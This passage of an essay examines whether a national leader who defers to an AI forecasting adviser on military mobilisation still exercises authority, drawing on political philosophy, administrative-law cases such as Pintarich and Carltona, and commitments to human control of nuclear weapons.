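Danaher doubts, though, that human review would protect people's role. Reviewers may be unable to follow the system, and those who can will probably be specialists whom nobody else can challenge. He also considers giving people AI assistants of their own. When he wrote, teams of people and computers were beating both people and computers alone at chess, but the best human players were not always the best partners, because they overruled the program when they should have deferred to it. He fears that people with such assistants would become "recipients of the wisdom of our AI-assistants"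 and stop shaping their own lives. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, which supports his point.

Danaher thinks people must be able to examine the factors that lead a system to its results. Knowing only its general purpose is too little, and knowing every detail is unnecessary. A leader who knows only that the adviser has an excellent record would fail this test, while one who knows that field hospitals have moved forward with the tanks might pass. The test seems reasonable for the order to mobilise, which the leader has to defend, but too strict for every forecast that contributes to it. Leaders have long relied on the judgement of experienced intelligence officers who couldn't fully explain it. Danaher would answer that this was already a flaw in government before computers and doesn't justify adding to it.

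*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that he oversimplifies. On this view, a lack of transparency makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by those duties in the relevant way, so the standards for human governments may not fit them. That might help defend an AI ruler, but not the leader at the border, who is a human official and, as Lazar argues, owes the public an explanation.

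### Advice about going to war

Most research on military AI concerns the battlefield. *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (Erskine and Miller, 2024) argues that AI will inevitably, and probably soon, also enter decisions about whether to fight at all. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. AI systems might act on their own, as when automated defences respond to a cyber attack, or two navies' underwater drones turn a chance meeting into a conflict that neither government wanted. Or they might give forecasts and recommendations to people who still have the final say.

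No leader makes a decision at the moment an automated defence acts, so anyone who exercises authority over it must do so earlier, by approving the system and setting its limits. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, wants Congress to pass laws that ensure strong oversight of such systems, according to UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*. The US constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, so a machine that could start one in seconds might bypass the legislature as well as the president.

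The leader at the border has the final say, but Erskine and Miller think that leaders in this position may still mistake an AI system's recommendation for the result of careful, even ethical, deliberation, because these systems imitate human judgement so well. The leader may then feel that the system shares the responsibility for going to war. They add that language models do not seek the truth and produce text that only sometimes corresponds to reality. This is hard to reconcile with systems that now forecast about as well as expert humans. But the danger they describe doesn't depend on the adviser being unreliable, and a leader may find it easier to feel relieved of responsibility when the adviser is nearly always right.

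This loss differs from the one that worries Danaher. A leader could understand every step of the adviser's reasoning and still think, when signing the order, that the system had made the decision.

International negotiations have mostly ignored the problem. Erskine and Miller explain that governments have concentrated on autonomous weapons, and that software that advises a cabinet does not look like a weapon, although it could help start a war fought with thousands of weapons. Cabinets also deliberate in secret, and states dislike any limit on their right to decide about war. In a sign of change, the UN General Assembly asked in December 2024 for views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons, and the secretary-general reported on the replies the following June.

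Existing law may already apply to careless deference. Deeks argues that international law sets out when states may use force but includes very little on how much care they must take in deciding. She thinks a state must at least act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. This standard can also apply to the decision to defer. Following an adviser might be reasonable if independent auditors had checked its record, but might not be if the leader had only the developer's word. A leader could not meet the standard just by saying that the system had made the decision.

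### What courts count as a decision

Judges have long dealt with officials who have a power but let someone else decide how to use it. The rules courts have developed for these cases are a useful test of what it means to exercise a power, though they would probably not determine whether the leader's order was valid, because courts seldom review decisions to go to war.

One rule forbids officials to let someone else dictate their decisions. In a 1970 English case, a company called Lavender wanted to dig gravel from good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court overturned the refusal, since the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. The housing minister could have consulted his colleague and given great weight to his views, but not allowed him a veto.

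This rule is hard to reconcile with pre-emption, under which the adviser's judgement replaces the leader's. The two are compatible if the leader lets the adviser settle only questions of fact. A court would hardly have objected if the housing minister had accepted his colleague's report on soil quality. But a leader who mobilises whenever the adviser recommends it gives the adviser the kind of control the agriculture minister had.

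Another rule forbids officials to "fetter" their discretion by following a policy so rigidly that they never consider an exception. British Oxygen spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and the government refused the company a grant because its policy excluded items under £25. In 1970 the House of Lords upheld the refusal. It held that a ministry may have a policy, or even a rule, provided it will listen to anyone with something new to say. By this standard, the cabinet may decide in advance to mobilise above 20 per cent, as long as the leader will still hear the foreign minister's account of the private call.

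The Carltona principle, under which an official's decision counts as the minister's, seems more favourable to delegation. During the Second World War, an official signed an order requisitioning a food factory, and its owners, Carltona Ltd, complained that the minister had never considered the matter. In 1943 the Court of Appeal held that the official could decide for the minister, because ministers have too much to do to take every decision themselves. The leader might try to treat the AI adviser as another official.

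But the principle depends on the minister answering to parliament for officials who can be questioned and disciplined, so it does not obviously extend to software. Some legislatures have not relied on it. Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, for example, expressly allows a computer program to make decisions that count as the agency's own. Some powers are also too serious for ministers to leave even to other people. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the Irish republican politician Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because the secretary of state had not personally considered the order detaining him. Parliament has since tried to reverse the ruling's effect. Sending a country's reservists to a border where war may break out is at least as serious as detaining one man.

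The closest case to a leader who signs an order drafted by an AI system is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million in tax, of which about A$335,000 was interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a computer template, which produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 as a "payout figure" that included interest. The official did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich relied on it, borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later said it had sent the letter in error, and it cancelled only part of the interest.

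All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would clear the whole debt. But two of them held that the tax office had never decided to cancel the interest. A decision, they said, requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay, but had reached no conclusion about the interest. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) traces the two-part test to an earlier immigration case. Pintarich tried to appeal again, but the High Court refused to hear the case (The Tax Institute, 2018).

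The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. He thought the expectation that a decision involves human thought might be becoming "an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the letter came from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. An official who dictates a letter and signs the typed copy without checking it can't disown it afterwards, and Kerr thought the same applied to this letter. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, also calls for a flexible, modern interpretation of what counts as a decision.

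Suppose the leader signs a mobilisation order without reading it. Kerr's approach gives the better answer about who is bound, because the reservists must be able to rely on the order and the leader should not be able to disown it if the war goes badly. But the majority's test is a better guide to whether the leader exercised any judgement. Under that test, installing the adviser is not enough. A leader who decided three years ago to rely on it reached a conclusion about the adviser but not about tonight's mobilisation, just as the official reached a conclusion about time to pay but not about interest. A leader who reads the warning, considers the adviser's record and decides to accept its forecast has reached a conclusion about mobilising, even though the leader has deferred.

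### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have made their clearest promises to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be worst. The US Department of Defense promised in a 2024 statement of its nuclear planning guidance, quoted by Erskine and Miller, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to maintain human control. In September 2024, 61 states supported a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI that also called for human control, and two months later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

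In January 2026, Erskine and Miller saw an international consensus on this. But these are political commitments, not treaty obligations, and a new government can change its policy. They also guarantee less than they may seem to, because they rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but a president who had a few minutes to approve the one option the system recommended would still be in the loop.

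The American promise and the Blueprint both cover "informing" a decision, so they apply to the advice as well as the launch. For example, an officer might have to confirm a warning before it reached the president. That would help if the officer could judge the warning. Petrov could, because he had his own reasons to doubt that five missiles were an attack. An officer who had only the system's conclusion would be in the loop but have no basis for judging the warning.

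### Four leaders

Suppose four countries border the same neighbour. They use the same adviser, receive the same warning, and mobilise. Only their leaders' positions differ.

The president chose the adviser after comparing it with two others, allows it only to make forecasts, and set the threshold with her cabinet. The prime minister inherited the adviser from his predecessor. He still has a team of analysts, and if he rejected the warning, he would face a bad week in parliament. The chancellor has the same legal right to refuse, but her government dismissed its analysts years ago, and her coalition would collapse if she overruled the adviser. The premier receives three options that neither he nor his staff can understand, and picks the one marked "recommended".

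The difference between the prime minister and the chancellor can be put as a formula. As before, let c be the harm done by mobilising needlessly and d the extra harm done if an attack finds the country unprepared. Let r be the cost of refusing the advice, as the leader weighs it. The leader will then refuse a recommendation to mobilise only if the chance of an attack is below

(c − r) / (c + d).

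Suppose a needless mobilisation is as bad as failing to mobilise before an attack. A leader who could refuse the adviser's recommendation to mobilise without penalty would do so if the chance of attack were below 50 per cent. If refusing is a fifth as bad for the prime minister as a needless mobilisation, he will refuse below 40 per cent, so he can still act on good evidence that the adviser is wrong. If refusing is at least as bad for the chancellor as a needless mobilisation, she will never refuse, even if she is certain that no attack is coming, so her legal right to refuse makes no difference to what she does.

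The views discussed so far disagree about who has lost authority.

| Way of judging | Who has lost authority |
|---|---|
| Raz's theory, judged only by results | None of them, if their orders are better than they would otherwise be |
| The pass-through objection | The chancellor and the premier, who add little except the power of their offices |
| The rule against dictation | Anyone who treats the advice as binding, which could include the president |
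| Danaher | The premier most clearly, and the public in any country where people can't examine the reasons |
| Erskine and Miller | Anyone who feels that the adviser is responsible for the order |

Judging only by results seems wrong in the premier's case. He can't tell whether the recommended option reflects what his country values, so he doesn't know whether the results are good in the sense that matters to Raz. The rule against dictation, unlike the formula, accounts for the possibility that the president could easily refuse but never think of doing so. If she signs every recommendation unread, she made a good decision when she carefully chose her adviser, but she isn't making the decisions she signs.

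The chancellor's position is harder to judge. Suppose her staff arrange for the order to go out unless she objects within ten minutes, and she says nothing. Philosophers have considered a similar question about whether people who stay in a country consent to its government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A. John Simmons thinks silence counts as consent only if everyone understands that it will, people know how and when to object, objecting is easy, and the consequences of objecting are not prohibitively bad. The chancellor's silence fails the last condition. She is like the man in David Hume's example who is carried onto a ship and can escape the captain's command only by jumping into a stormy sea, so that staying aboard doesn't show he accepts the captain's authority.

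On the other hand, a terrible alternative doesn't always cancel a commitment. A soldier who surrenders to save his life is still bound by his promise to lay down his arms. The chancellor may have judged that the government falling on the night of a possible invasion would be worse than a needless mobilisation. If so, she exercised judgement about the consequences of refusing rather than about the attack. The order is hers and she should answer for it, even though it is no evidence that she agreed with the adviser.

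Her country lost most of its control earlier, when the government dismissed its analysts. That decision may have seemed a sensible way to save money, and the leader who made it had every right to do so. A leader can therefore exercise authority in a way that leaves the office with less of it.

The premier is worse off than the chancellor. The chancellor knows that she can't refuse, so she can tell parliament and ask for the analysts back. The premier may believe that he chose among three options, when he would have signed whichever one had the label.

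### When the adviser becomes indispensable

The argument that a leader exercises authority by deferring has a problem when the government can't do without its adviser. Raz's test compares following the adviser with judging alone. Suppose the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and the leader 70 per cent. If the leader stops practising and falls to 55 per cent, the gap grows from 20 points to 35, and the case for deferring looks stronger even though the adviser is no better. If the adviser then declined to 65 per cent, the leader would still do better by following it than by judging alone, but worse than the leader once did without any adviser.

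Dependence on an adviser can therefore create its own justification by eroding the skills of the leader and officials. To avoid this, a government should compare the adviser with the judgement they could have if they kept up their skills, not with the judgement they have left. The adviser at 65 per cent fails that comparison, so the government has a reason to rebuild its own expertise, although it may have to keep following the adviser in the meantime.

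Dependence also changes who is harmed when a leader refuses to follow an adviser's plan. If the chancellor would only lose her job, she ought to refuse when the public interest requires it, however hard that is. But suppose her country's air defences, supply trains and allies all run on the plan's timetable, so that departing from it would leave troops without fuel. Refusing would then harm the public, which is a real reason to comply. A conscientious leader might follow a plan she thought mistaken because she no longer had a safe alternative.

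The adviser, or whoever controls it, then has a great deal of power. Lazar measures power by how much it affects people, how much of their lives it covers, and how many people are subject to it. An indispensable adviser has a large effect on the leader, across much of the leader's life. If one company supplies the same adviser to 20 governments, many people are also subject to its power, and a single change to the system could move 20 countries towards war or away from it.

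Such a company may also change its terms. Erskine and Miller describe how OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024 and Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Both changes made the companies' systems more available to armed forces, but the companies could tighten their rules again. A government with no alternative would then depend on a supplier's policy for part of its power to defend itself. Erskine and Miller warn that such dependence begins to challenge the state's monopoly on the legitimate use of force.

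A government can limit its dependence on the adviser by keeping a small team of analysts with their own sources, holding exercises with the adviser switched off, and having the leader judge some minor questions before seeing the forecast. If the leader decided ten minor questions in every 100 without the adviser, and was right about seven of them instead of nine, the country would make only two more small mistakes. But the leader would keep some practice in judging, and the government would have a record showing whether its own judgement was getting worse.
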